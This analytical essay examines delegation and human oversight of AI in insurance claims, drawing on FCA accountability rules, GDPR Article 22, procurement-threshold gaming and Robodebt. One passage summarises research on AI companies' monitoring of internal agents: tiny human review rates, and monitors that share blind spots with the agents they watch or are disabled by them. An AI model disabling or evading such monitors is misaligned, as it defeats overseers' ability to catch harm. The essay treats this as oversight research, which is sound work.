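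Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* describes three options on which the FCA consulted: requiring every firm to give a senior manager a new responsibility for AI, adding AI to existing managers' statements, or issuing guidance on what reasonable steps mean. A single owner would be easy to find when something went wrong, but the head of claims might then treat a faulty recommendation as that person's problem, even though she is the one who sees the complaints about roofs. Guidance fits the regime better, provided it is specific enough to use.

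The FCA has consistently refused to write special rules for AI. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, a law firm's article from December 2025, reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the FCA did not intend to introduce prescriptive AI rules. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, argued that the technology changes every three to six months. That is a strong argument against a detailed rulebook, which could be out of date before it took effect, but a weaker one against explaining what a manager should do given how fast the technology changes.

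Early in 2026, the Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance for firms by the end of the year. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported similar calls from lawyers, who feared that gaps in the rules could leave senior managers liable for AI failures.

The handbook changes that April did little to help with delegation. The guidance on SC3, the delegation rule, still dates from March 2016. The FCA's revised examples of breaches of SC2, the rule on regulatory compliance, include failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm notifies the FCA when it must, and failing to ensure that staff and contractors report such matters promptly. These examples could matter to the head of claims once she discovers the underpayments.

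According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the FCA asked firms in May what good practice with AI looks like and repeated that it planned no AI-specific rules. After the Mills Review, A&O Shearman (*Report issued by the Mills Review*) expected the regime to stay the same, with some clarification about autonomous AI and a publication on good and poor practice later in the year.

The publication appeared on 19 October 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), updated on 1 December, gives examples from the regulator's supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its own AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists its three main subjects as governance and accountability, the treatment of customers, and operational resilience. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026,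 *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

The FCA met the committee's deadline, but David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, said the result explained little about what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). On 24 November the FCA issued a further update about AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports its reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers. Few people had disputed that, but there is disagreement about how much a manager has to do to meet those obligations. The question may soon matter a good deal, as Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA has found failings at more than 200 firms.

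Existing guidance addresses part of the firms' worry. The FCA does not expect a manager to be an expert in every aspect of a complex business. She should know enough to understand its risks, and should seek an independent opinion if neither she nor the people she works with can explain them. The head of claims therefore needs to know that a change to the price list could make hundreds of settlements wrong at once, but she doesn't have to understand how a neural network processes a photograph of a roof.

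She could also guard against such changes without examining the model. The insurer could keep 200 old claims whose correct settlements two experienced handlers have agreed, and run them through the system after every update, including data updates. If 20 of them were roof claims that need scaffolding, all 20 would come out about £900 too low on the first day. A supplier might make changes without announcing them, so the insurer should require notice in the contract and also rerun the claims every week. Under COCON 4.2, failing to review an outside contractor's performance on delegated work can itself be a breach.

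Models that keep learning after a firm has deployed them would need more than this. Mills discusses such models, which are harder to test and audit. A written delegation that covers "version 4.2" means little if the system changes slightly every day. The insurer could refuse to let the model learn between scheduled releases, or make the delegation depend on the latest test result instead of a version number. It would also have to record each recommendation and the information behind it, because the system might give a different answer by the time anyone investigated.

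These precautions cost a large insurer little, and it could reasonably be expected to take them. A small firm that buys its software from a dominant supplier may be unable to get notice of changes, let alone stop them. It could still run its old claims through the system every Monday, but its senior manager would need to decide in advance how bad the results must be for her staff to go back to settling claims without it.

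## The view that human approval is a weak safeguard, and the case for AI review

Every arrangement described so far relies on people like Peter Hughes to notice when an AI recommendation is wrong. Sceptics doubt they can do this reliably. Some want organisations to prove that human oversight works before depending on it. Others, including several AI developers, would let another AI system do the first review and show people only the exceptions.

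### Green's argument

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate, biased or hard to explain.
2. Policymakers allow this on condition that a person oversees the results.
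3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking that these policies assign to them.
4. The policies therefore leave the faults in place while making the algorithms look safe enough to adopt.
5. When an algorithm harms someone, the vendor and the agency can shift the blame to front-line staff.

Green gave one practical reason for the third step when he told the Financial Times that overseers are on a tight schedule and have many cases to review (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Experiments on how people check AI output test that step better than any argument.

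The fourth step can hold even if people catch some mistakes. Suppose an insurer's software makes 1,000 wrong recommendations a year, and the board believes that team leaders catch 900 of them. If they actually catch 300, 700 mistakes reach customers instead of the 100 the board expected. The board may have approved a system that it would have rejected had it known.

Human reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes, but they also overrule some recommendations that were right. Suppose the software gets 40 of 400 claims wrong. The team leaders correct 10 of those but wrongly overrule 15 of the 360 it got right. The insurer now makes 45 mistakes, five more than the software would have made alone.

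More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that people correct, and *f* the share of right ones that they spoil. Human approval reduces the number of mistakes only when:

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

This condition gets harder to meet as the software improves. If only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, a team leader who corrects half of them must spoil fewer than about one in 200 of the correct ones. But the formula counts every mistake equally, so a team leader who spoils a few small settlements may still be worth having if he catches a refusal that would have left someone without heating.

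### Proof before use

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and give empirical evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

The head of claims could at least partly meet the first requirement with an experiment on 400 old claims whose correct settlements she knows, comparing the software alone, handlers alone, and handlers using the software. If the handlers using the software do no better than the software alone, she has no grounds for calling their approval a safeguard. She could retrain them and test again, or give up the system. If the software alone did well enough, she could propose to automate some claims openly, although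 Green would still ask whether software ought to make that kind of decision.

A private insurer has no electorate to consult, so its board would probably have to take that role, perhaps publishing the results so that customers' groups could challenge them. Board members may also sign papers without reading them, but they would be judging one system with test results in front of them, whereas Hughes judges up to 60 claims a week. Handlers may be more careful than usual in an experiment, so the insurer would need to repeat it during ordinary work.

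Green's remedy could keep a useful system out of service for months. That delay would harm customers if handlers working alone make more mistakes than the software does, so the experiment needs a group of handlers who work without it.

### Authority that exists only on paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a less drastic position. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) examines a dozen mistaken assumptions about oversight, including the assumption that the people who supervise a system have the authority to decide.

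A written delegation formally gives Hughes that authority, but he may still be afraid to use it, because the mistake is his alone if he rejects a good recommendation, whereas he can say the software was also wrong if he accepts a bad one. The EDPS also points out that people may feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with complex or specialised data.

Managers can weaken this authority further. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated welfare debt notices, the EDPS says that performance targets rewarded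 volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

The same thing could happen in the claims office without anyone amending a delegation. Hughes's monthly report includes the number of recommendations he changed. If his manager asks him to explain every change but never asks about the recommendations he accepted, he will soon learn that accepting them is safer. She should examine some of the recommendations he accepted and some of those he changed.

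EDPS also rejects the idea that human oversight can make up for a defective system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsuitable cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch such errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

Unlike Green, EDPS mostly wants to repair human oversight. It proposes giving reviewers enough time, showing them examples of the system's failures during training, and having outside auditors examine how much reviewers depend on its output. Where speed matters less, reviewers could record their own decision before they see the system's. Two people could also judge a grave case without knowing each other's answer. At ten minutes a claim, having two people judge all 480 of the claims office's weekly cases would take 160 hours instead of 80, so the insurer would have to reserve this for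 claims where a wrong decision could do the most harm.

### When a human decision counts as automated

A decision may still count as automated in law even if a person signs it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

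In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the court considered whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA is a German credit information agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. After a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision.

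The court disagreed, holding that producing the score was an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges relied on the German court's statement that, in practice, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The fact that people at a bank might be involved did not help SCHUFA, because they followed the scores almost every time, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

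The court also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, while Hughes works for the insurer that uses the claims system, but the reasoning could still apply. If a team leader refuses nearly every claim that the software recommends refusing, and can't show that he considered them himself, a court may well treat the recommendation as the decision. A high rate of agreement does not on its own prove that he failed to consider the claims, since the software may be accurate. The insurer would need to show what he read, how long he spent on it, and what happened when he disagreed.

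(UK courts do not have to follow new CJEU rulings, so the judgment would not bind the office in Leeds. It would matter to a sister company in Dublin.)

If the decision does count as automated, the insurer needs one of the three exceptions. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the customer put her case to a person and contest the result. Customers who ask for a person's attention therefore get it, but a customer who doesn't realise her settlement is too low has no reason to ask.

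EU legislators have considered loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. National governments were due to discuss the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 27 February. The digital rights network EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the governments' first compromise no longer contained the proposal to weaken the article.

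The EDPS offers no legal interpretation, but its practical advice fits the SCHUFA ruling. When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and design its safeguards accordingly. For the head of claims, this means asking whether she would be content to let the software settle these claims alone. If she wouldn't, she needs better evidence than a column of approvals to show that her team leaders are improving on the software's decisions.

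### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the person who takes the blame in Green's fifth step a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. This person protects the technology by absorbing the blame, "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of a passage that EDPS quotes.

EDPS's account of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how this can happen. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She was plainly at fault, but the National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber's system did too little to ensure that she was paying attention. If the investigation had stopped at the driver, Uber's other cars would have remained just as dangerous.

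A junior delegate is very exposed to this kind of blame. In the scaffolding case, the files of all 450 underpaid customers would show a team leader's approval. Hughes, whose name is on the settlements, had about ten minutes for each claim. He did not choose the supplier, and nobody told him that the price list had changed. The files don't name the people who made those choices.

A careful written delegation can even make this worse. Hughes passed the test on version 4.2, which shows that the head of claims chose a competent delegate, but a manager could also use that result to argue that he knew how the software failed and should have noticed. Her retained responsibility protects him only if investigators also examine her decisions and the supplier's.

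When someone misses an alert, EDPS recommends that the organisation ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures were good enough. The claims system could store, with each approval, the recommendation, the version of the price list and how many other claims the team leader decided that day. These records would show whether the team leader had a realistic chance of spotting the fault, though they would not excuse someone who approved claims without opening them.

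### Letting AI review first

If people check badly because they have too much to check, an organisation could give them less. In an invented example, a second AI system examines all 480 of the week's recommendations, 24 of which are wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. The idea is attractive because people would then check about 42 recommendations instead of 480, and about 19 of those 42 would be wrong.

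| | Team leaders check everything | AI review first |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that people read | 480 | 42 |
| Time for each, out of 80 hours | 10 minutes | Nearly 2 hours |
| Share of the errors they see that they correct | One third | Nine tenths |
| Errors that reach customers | 16 | 7 |

The result depends on the second system failing on different claims from the first. If both used the price list that omits scaffolding, the reviewer would pass every underpaid roof claim, and no person would see them. An insurer should therefore use a reviewer from a different supplier, with different data, where it can. People should also read a random sample of the claims the reviewer did not flag. EDPS warns that sampling usually finds mistakes after they have done harm, and that customers outside the sample may get no remedy. When the head of claims finds a fault in the sample, she needs to search for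 every other claim it could have affected.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety with more than 100 contributors, accepts that people cannot approve everything. In its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. They want people to decide at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. At other points, people could monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use AI to help them oversee it.

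They also report that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify "approval fatigue" as a weakness, because users who see many confirmation requests start to accept them without scrutiny. Microsoft has argued that agents should escalate only high-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic's own data suggest that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. Those users still oversee their agents in some form, though the data do not establish that they interrupt at the right moments.

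### Earning a lighter check

Under the Singapore Consensus, an organisation may relax its approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable, as a sensible manager does with a new team leader. However, showing reliability takes a lot of evidence if the mistakes that matter are rare.

Suppose the head of claims wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 contains a serious error. She would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen claims and find no serious errors. The whole claims office takes more than six weeks to decide that many claims. If the supplier then makes a significant change to the software, she has to start again.

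How she counts the errors also matters. If team leaders approve everything without reading it, the software will appear to have a perfect record, and she may then remove the check that was failing to find its mistakes. The evidence for relaxing approval must therefore come from people who settle the claims without first seeing the recommendation, not from approval rates. Bengio and colleagues recommend using data on an agent's demonstrated performance, but concede that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy.

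### How few flagged records people read

AI companies already rely on AI review on a large scale, using AI monitors to search the records of their internal agents' work for harmful or unwanted behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's published reports, say the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people read about 0.0001% of the agents' activity there, or less. They also infer from OpenAI's own reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' records went to people for review.

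Small percentages do not by themselves show that the monitoring is poor. Many of the records are presumably routine, and many flags may be false alarms. Anthropic's AI systems filter and summarise the flagged records before people choose among them, so the 50 are probably more worrying than a random 50. But those people depend on AI at every earlier stage. If the filter drops a serious case, nobody sees it, and a summary may leave out the detail that makes a case serious.

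Monitors can also have gaps in their coverage, share blind spots with the agents they watch, or be disabled by those agents. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, and other outside testers have examined some of the monitors, but no company has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

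Speed is another difficulty. In one incident, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden increase in serious flags would cause longer delays, since people reviewing 50 a week would need almost two years to read 5,000. A company could review flags faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt whether this would be enough.

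An insurer should not copy these proportions, because every claim affects a customer, while most of an agent's records do not involve a decision about a member of the public. It could copy the test with planted flaws, and it should have the software stop settling claims when the number of unread flags passes a set limit.

### Who answers when the reviewer is an AI

Suppose the first system recommends paying £3,000 for a damaged floor when the right amount is £8,000, the second finds nothing wrong, and the insurer pays the £3,000. Neither system can answer to the board or lose its job. Bengio and colleagues say that methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage, and that developers, platform providers and the organisations using the agents each control different safeguards.

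Within the insurer, it can be clearer who is responsible. Someone decided which claims the second system could clear, how suspicious a claim had to look before the system flagged it, and how many unflagged claims people would read. That person delegated approval to the system and should answer for the claims approved under that delegation. The insurer shouldn't have Hughes sign the 438 unflagged claims in a batch at the end of the week, because he would add no scrutiny and would take the blame for the errors of two systems instead of one.

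Review by a second AI system does not make a decision any less automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. An insurer subject to the regulation would still need one of the exceptions whenever the settlement significantly affects the customer. The EDPS, drawing on work by the scholar Laux, adds that organisations should disclose whether their human oversight relies on AI, and what data and methods it uses. Without this disclosure, a customer told that "our team has reviewed your claim" would reasonably assume that a person had opened it.

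The insurer can avoid much of the difficulty by letting the two systems clear only claims they would pay in full. Every reduction or refusal would go to a person, much as Allianz sends possible rejections of food-spoilage claims to experienced handlers. The floor claim would then reach Hughes because the customer had asked for £8,000. The head of claims would still answer for payments the systems make without Hughes, so she needs control over the second system's settings. If the supplier can raise the flagging threshold in an overnight update, the number of claims people read could fall from 42 to 20 without her approval.

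## Whether limits on money and risk catch the harm that matters

The claims office uses limits, such as £25,000 a claim or a "medium" risk level, to decide which claims a senior person sees. Supporters of delegation trust such limits because they are clear and easy to apply, and software can enforce many of them. Critics reply that staff game the limits by keeping decisions just below them, and that a limit on each decision can't catch harm that adds up across hundreds of small decisions. Government purchasing offers good evidence on gaming, because the rules often change at a fixed contract value and economists can compare the contracts on either side.

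### Contracts just below the line

In July 2006 the Czech Republic began letting public bodies avoid open auctions for contracts they expected to cost less than a set limit. Officials could instead pick at least five firms and invite only those to bid. For construction the limit was 20 million crowns, about $1 million. Officials estimated the cost themselves before the bidding, and firms could bid more than the estimate.

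Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, compared the estimated values of contracts before and after the reform and found that contracts clustered just below the new limits. The number of contracts valued no more than 250,000 crowns below the limit rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. Officials appear to have manipulated the value of about 11% of the contracts they awarded under the new procedure.

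Contracts just below the line also became three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. An official could therefore have invited a firm that he partly owned without anyone finding out. The data don't show how often that happened, or whether the work was any worse, so nobody can say how much the manipulation harmed the public.

In Italy, giving buyers more discretion over public works contracts seems to have done little damage. Contracts above €300,000 nearly always had to go to open auction, while below that buyers could more easily choose which firms to invite. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2016), in *The effect of discretion on procurement performance*, compared projects just above and just below the threshold, which should otherwise be much alike. Buyers with more discretion gave work to the same firm more often. That could mean favouritism, but the observed outcomes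 were no worse and may have been better. The economists' VoxEU summary reports that repeat winners finished their work faster, so many buyers were probably going back to firms that had served them well.

This comparison is valid only if officials don't manipulate contract values, so Coviello and his co-authors left out road works, where contracts seemed to bunch at the threshold. Their result therefore applies to projects with no obvious manipulation. They warn that it may not hold in countries with lighter regulation than Italy's.

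The clearest evidence that gaming a limit does not necessarily cause harm comes from the United States. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) studied the contract value below which federal contracting officers may use simplified procedures. This threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year. Contracts had bunched just below $100,000, and after a year of transition they bunched just below $150,000 instead.

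Carril found little sign that officers produced this pattern by splitting large contracts in two. The bunching looked almost the same among offices that bought only once from a given firm in a year. The number of contracts also rose after the threshold was raised, whereas less splitting would have reduced it. He estimates that the higher threshold led to about 4,000 extra contracts a year, worth more than $500 million. Officers had apparently been shrinking some purchases, and giving up others, to avoid the paperwork.

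For contracts between $100,000 and $150,000, which no longer had to follow the full rules, cost overruns then fell by $2,800 on average, or 32%, and delays by 5.7 days, or 7%. Some of the improvement could reflect a change in what officers bought, although the results barely changed when Carril accounted for the office and the product.

Carril's model may explain why a similar limit could do harm in one country and little in another. The full rules cost the buyer and seller about $12,800 a contract, and they save money only when the officer would otherwise have overpaid. He estimates that officers who share the government's aims handle more than 82% of purchases. The best limit depends on how far the delegate's interests differ from the senior approver's, as in the economic theory of caps. Carril estimates that the best limit for the United States is $345,000, well above the limits he studied.

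The head of claims can look for the same pattern in her own office. In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) distinguish two ways Colombian officials stay under a threshold. They reduce a contract's value (shifting) or divide it into several contracts (splitting). She has already dealt with splitting by adding together everything a customer claims for one event. Shifting is harder to prevent, because a team leader with a £25,300 roof claim can persuade the customer to leave out £400 for the gutter to bring it under the limit.

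Suppose in one month her team leaders decide 12 claims worth between £23,000 and £24,000 and 30 worth between £24,000 and £25,000, but send up only two worth between £25,000 and £26,000. She should read the 30 claims just under the £25,000 limit. If the team leaders have been reducing claims to stay under it and spare customers a week's wait, the limit is costing those customers money. Raising it, or deciding the claims above it faster, would help more than a reprimand.

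### Small mistakes with a common cause

A faulty AI system can do a lot of damage even if everyone keeps to the limits. Suppose the system recommends payment on 400 claims a week and overpays 5% of them by £1,000. The insurer loses £20,000 a week, or just over £1 million a year. A £3,000 claim is paid at £4,000, so none of the faulty payments comes near the £25,000 limit. If the head of claims lowered the limit to £10,000, she would have to read many more sound claims and still miss the overpayments. Each of her eight team leaders sees two or three overpayments among 50 claims, probably too few to reveal a pattern.

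The £20,000 is an average, and the loss in a given week may be much higher or lower. Let *N* be the number of claims, *p* the chance that the system gets a claim wrong, *L* the loss on each wrong claim, and *ρ* the correlation between the mistakes on any two claims. When *ρ* is 0, a mistake on one claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, and when *ρ* is 1, the system gets either every claim right or every claim wrong.

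For one claim, the variance of the loss (its average squared distance from the mean) is *p*(1 − *p*)*L*². The variances of *N* independent claims simply add up to *Np*(1 − *p*)*L*². If the claims share errors, each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of claims adds another *ρp*(1 − *p*)*L*², so the total variance becomes:

*Np*(1 − *p*)*L*²[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

The standard deviation, the square root of this, measures in pounds how far a week's loss typically falls from the average.

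| Claims a week | Average loss | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one team leader) | £2,500 | £1,500 | £5,100 |
| 400 (the whole office) | £20,000 | £4,400 | £39,000 |
| 800 | £40,000 | £6,200 | £78,000 |

Independent mistakes tend to even out as the number of claims grows, but at *ρ* = 0.2 mistakes are shared enough that those in the office's 400 claims even out no better than those in five independent claims would.

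Even a correlation of 0.2 can describe a system that works very well most of the time but occasionally fails badly. For example, the system might get only 1% of claims wrong in six weeks out of seven, which costs £4,000 a week. In the seventh, a bad price list makes it get 29% wrong, which costs £116,000. The average is still £20,000 a week, but a manager who examined a good week would think the system excellent. Real faults also last until someone finds them, so the bad weeks would tend to come one after another.

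Eight team leaders working without software are unlikely to misprice scaffolding in the same way in the same week, though they make mistakes too, perhaps more of them. Once they all rely on one system, they share its errors, and the more readily they accept its recommendations, the higher *ρ* becomes.

### Totals, error rates and stops

Because the loss grows with *N*, the head of claims needs a total limit that covers the AI system as well as each team leader. Peter Hughes may decide no more than 60 claims a week, but eight team leaders, each keeping to that limit, can still approve 480 claims with the same fault. Capping the number of claims as well as their value also matters, because a system that underpaid customers would use up a payment limit more slowly and could affect more people before anyone had to stop.

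A limit on the total restricts the damage but doesn't reveal that anything is wrong. If the 400 claims come to £1.2 million, an extra £20,000 is less than 2% of the total, and nobody would notice it among the normal variation. To find the mistakes, the head of claims needs a limit on the error rate. Each week an experienced handler could settle 40 randomly chosen claims without seeing the system's recommendations, which takes under seven hours at ten minutes a claim. If the system got four or more wrong, the office would stop using it until someone found out why.

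In the example, this rule would stop the system in more than 99.9% of bad weeks and fewer than 0.1% of good ones. It would catch a steady error rate of 5% in only about 14% of weeks, so the head of claims should also add up the weekly samples over each month. A second limit of five mistakes in a month's 160 claims would catch the steady fault about 90% of the time, with a false alarm in roughly one good month in 43.

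Shared faults often begin with a change to the system, so the head of claims should also require a stop after each change, including a change to the data. The office could settle the first 100 claims under the new version and hold the rest until a handler has checked 40 of them. If the change has made 29% of recommendations wrong, the fault costs about £29,000. If it ran for four weeks until the monthly report, it would cost £464,000. The other customers would wait perhaps a day longer, and team leaders can settle urgent claims from the file in the meantime.

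These controls work only if someone knows the right answer. If the insurer misreads its own policy, the handler may make the same mistake and mark every wrong settlement as correct.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did this kind of harm on a national scale with a simple automated calculation and no modern AI. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. Recipients reported their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, recipients had to produce evidence that they had reported correctly. If they couldn't, the department demanded money.

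A woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job, go on benefits and correctly report that she is earning nothing. The scheme averages her annual income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight, so it counts A$500 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns (a simplification of the real rules), the department demands A$3,250 that she does not owe.

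A limit on the size of each debt would have let that demand through, because the amount would be small for a government department, though not for someone who had recently been unemployed. ACOSS (2026), a national body that speaks for welfare organisations, says the scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people. Canberra Daily reports that people have linked it to a number of suicides.

The mistakes also shared a cause, which was averaging. It gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can go wrong for anyone whose earnings vary, as many recipients' did. A Royal Commission concluded in July 2023 that the results were frequently inaccurate and that the method did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out these findings and the history of the scheme's approval.

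Approval for Robodebt came from about as high in government as any rule for escalating the gravest decisions could require. On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, authorised the department to develop the proposal. On 25 March the Expenditure Review Committee of Cabinet approved it as part of a package, one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio alone.

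But the submission to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that using averages to work out people's entitlements was unlawful. Ministers had the authority to refuse the scheme but lacked the two facts that would have given them most reason to. The US rule that an independent reviewer's comments must reach the official who accepts the risk addresses this weakness, as long as the comments arrive unedited.

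The next check failed for a similar reason. By the end of 2016 the public was complaining about inaccurate debts, and in January 2017 the department paused the scheme to fix problems with how it ran. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme resumed and ran until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised, in September 2019, that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money it had collected.

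A limit on error rates might have stopped Robodebt much earlier. During the 2015 pilot, officials could have obtained payslips from employers for a few hundred cases and counted how often averaging produced a debt that the person did not owe. The scheme's design discouraged this check by leaving recipients to find the mistakes. If a recipient had lost an old payslip, or paid because she was frightened, her debt would have looked correct in the department's figures. The Solicitor-General, however, objected to the method itself. No sample could have settled whether the law allowed it, so the scheme also needed a legal opinion that its approvers could read for themselves.

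The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

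The NACC found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that Morrison was entitled to rely on his department's advice. That may be a fair test of corruption, but it is a low standard for approving a system. A minister or head of claims who must answer for a system's results should at least ask how it reaches them and whether anyone has advised against using it.

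### Who sets the risk level

Risk levels are supposed to catch harm that money limits miss, and they can do this for a single case. The £900 boiler claim went to the head of claims because an 84-year-old customer had no heating. But grading cases one at a time doesn't account for how many there are. Someone grading one Robodebt demand could have called its effects moderate and reversible, since the government could return the money. Under Canada's 2024 rules, such effects belonged at level II, where nobody had to approve the system.

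The head of claims therefore needs to grade the system's risk separately, based on the harm to each person and how many people one fault could affect before anybody stopped it. A mistake that costs a customer £900 might be a medium risk in a single file. If the same fault could affect 450 customers before the quarterly review, the insurer should treat the system as high risk or review it more often.

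Team leaders, like project teams, can benefit from the grade they assign. A team leader may give a claim a lower grade because he is sure of the answer and the customer is waiting, or a higher one to get an awkward file off his desk. If the AI system assigns the grade, it will tend to make the same mistake on every similar claim. Robodebt's officials left the worst facts out of the submission, which had the same effect as lowering the grade.

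Economists' methods for detecting manipulated contracts could also help here. If Canadian departments were understating the risk of systems to avoid senior approval, their risk scores should cluster just below the boundaries between levels. An outsider could check this from the published assessments. A small cluster would be weak evidence of manipulation, since real safeguards also lower a score.

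The head of claims can have a second person regrade a sample of files without seeing the first grade. Suppose 10 of the 400 claims each week are high risk, but team leaders grade three of them as low or medium, leaving 393 claims at those grades. A second person who regrades 50 of the 393 has about a 34% chance of finding at least one of the three in a given week, and about 81% over four weeks. That is slow if the claims involve people without heating. A minimum grade set by the software takes effect immediately, so the second grader can concentrate on claims that need judgement.

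If the head of claims finds that a team leader graded a claim too low, she should reopen it before asking about motives. She should also check when the mistakes happen. If most happen late on Friday, when the only alternative is to leave a customer waiting until Monday, a stricter definition of "high risk" won't help much, and she needs someone senior on duty that afternoon.

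## Whether subordinates judge well when an AI recommends

The insurer's limits determine which claims reach Peter Hughes, but not how well he decides them. Supporters of delegation expect him to decide better than the head of claims because he is closer to the facts. He may have that advantage when he investigates a claim himself, but not when he mostly reads what an AI system has written about it. Economists have compared junior and senior approvers in government purchasing and bank lending, but without AI. Experiments with doctors are a better guide to how software recommendations affect judgment.

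### Buying paper and ink in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. These officers buy ordinary supplies, such as paper and printer ink, for public offices. An accountant from a separate office has to approve each purchase before the government pays, and can delay it by asking for more documents.

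The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy, some the chance of a bonus for getting good value, some both, and the rest neither. Officers with more autonomy could spend a sum of cash without the accountant's prior approval. For their other purchases, the accountant could demand only the documents on a fixed list.

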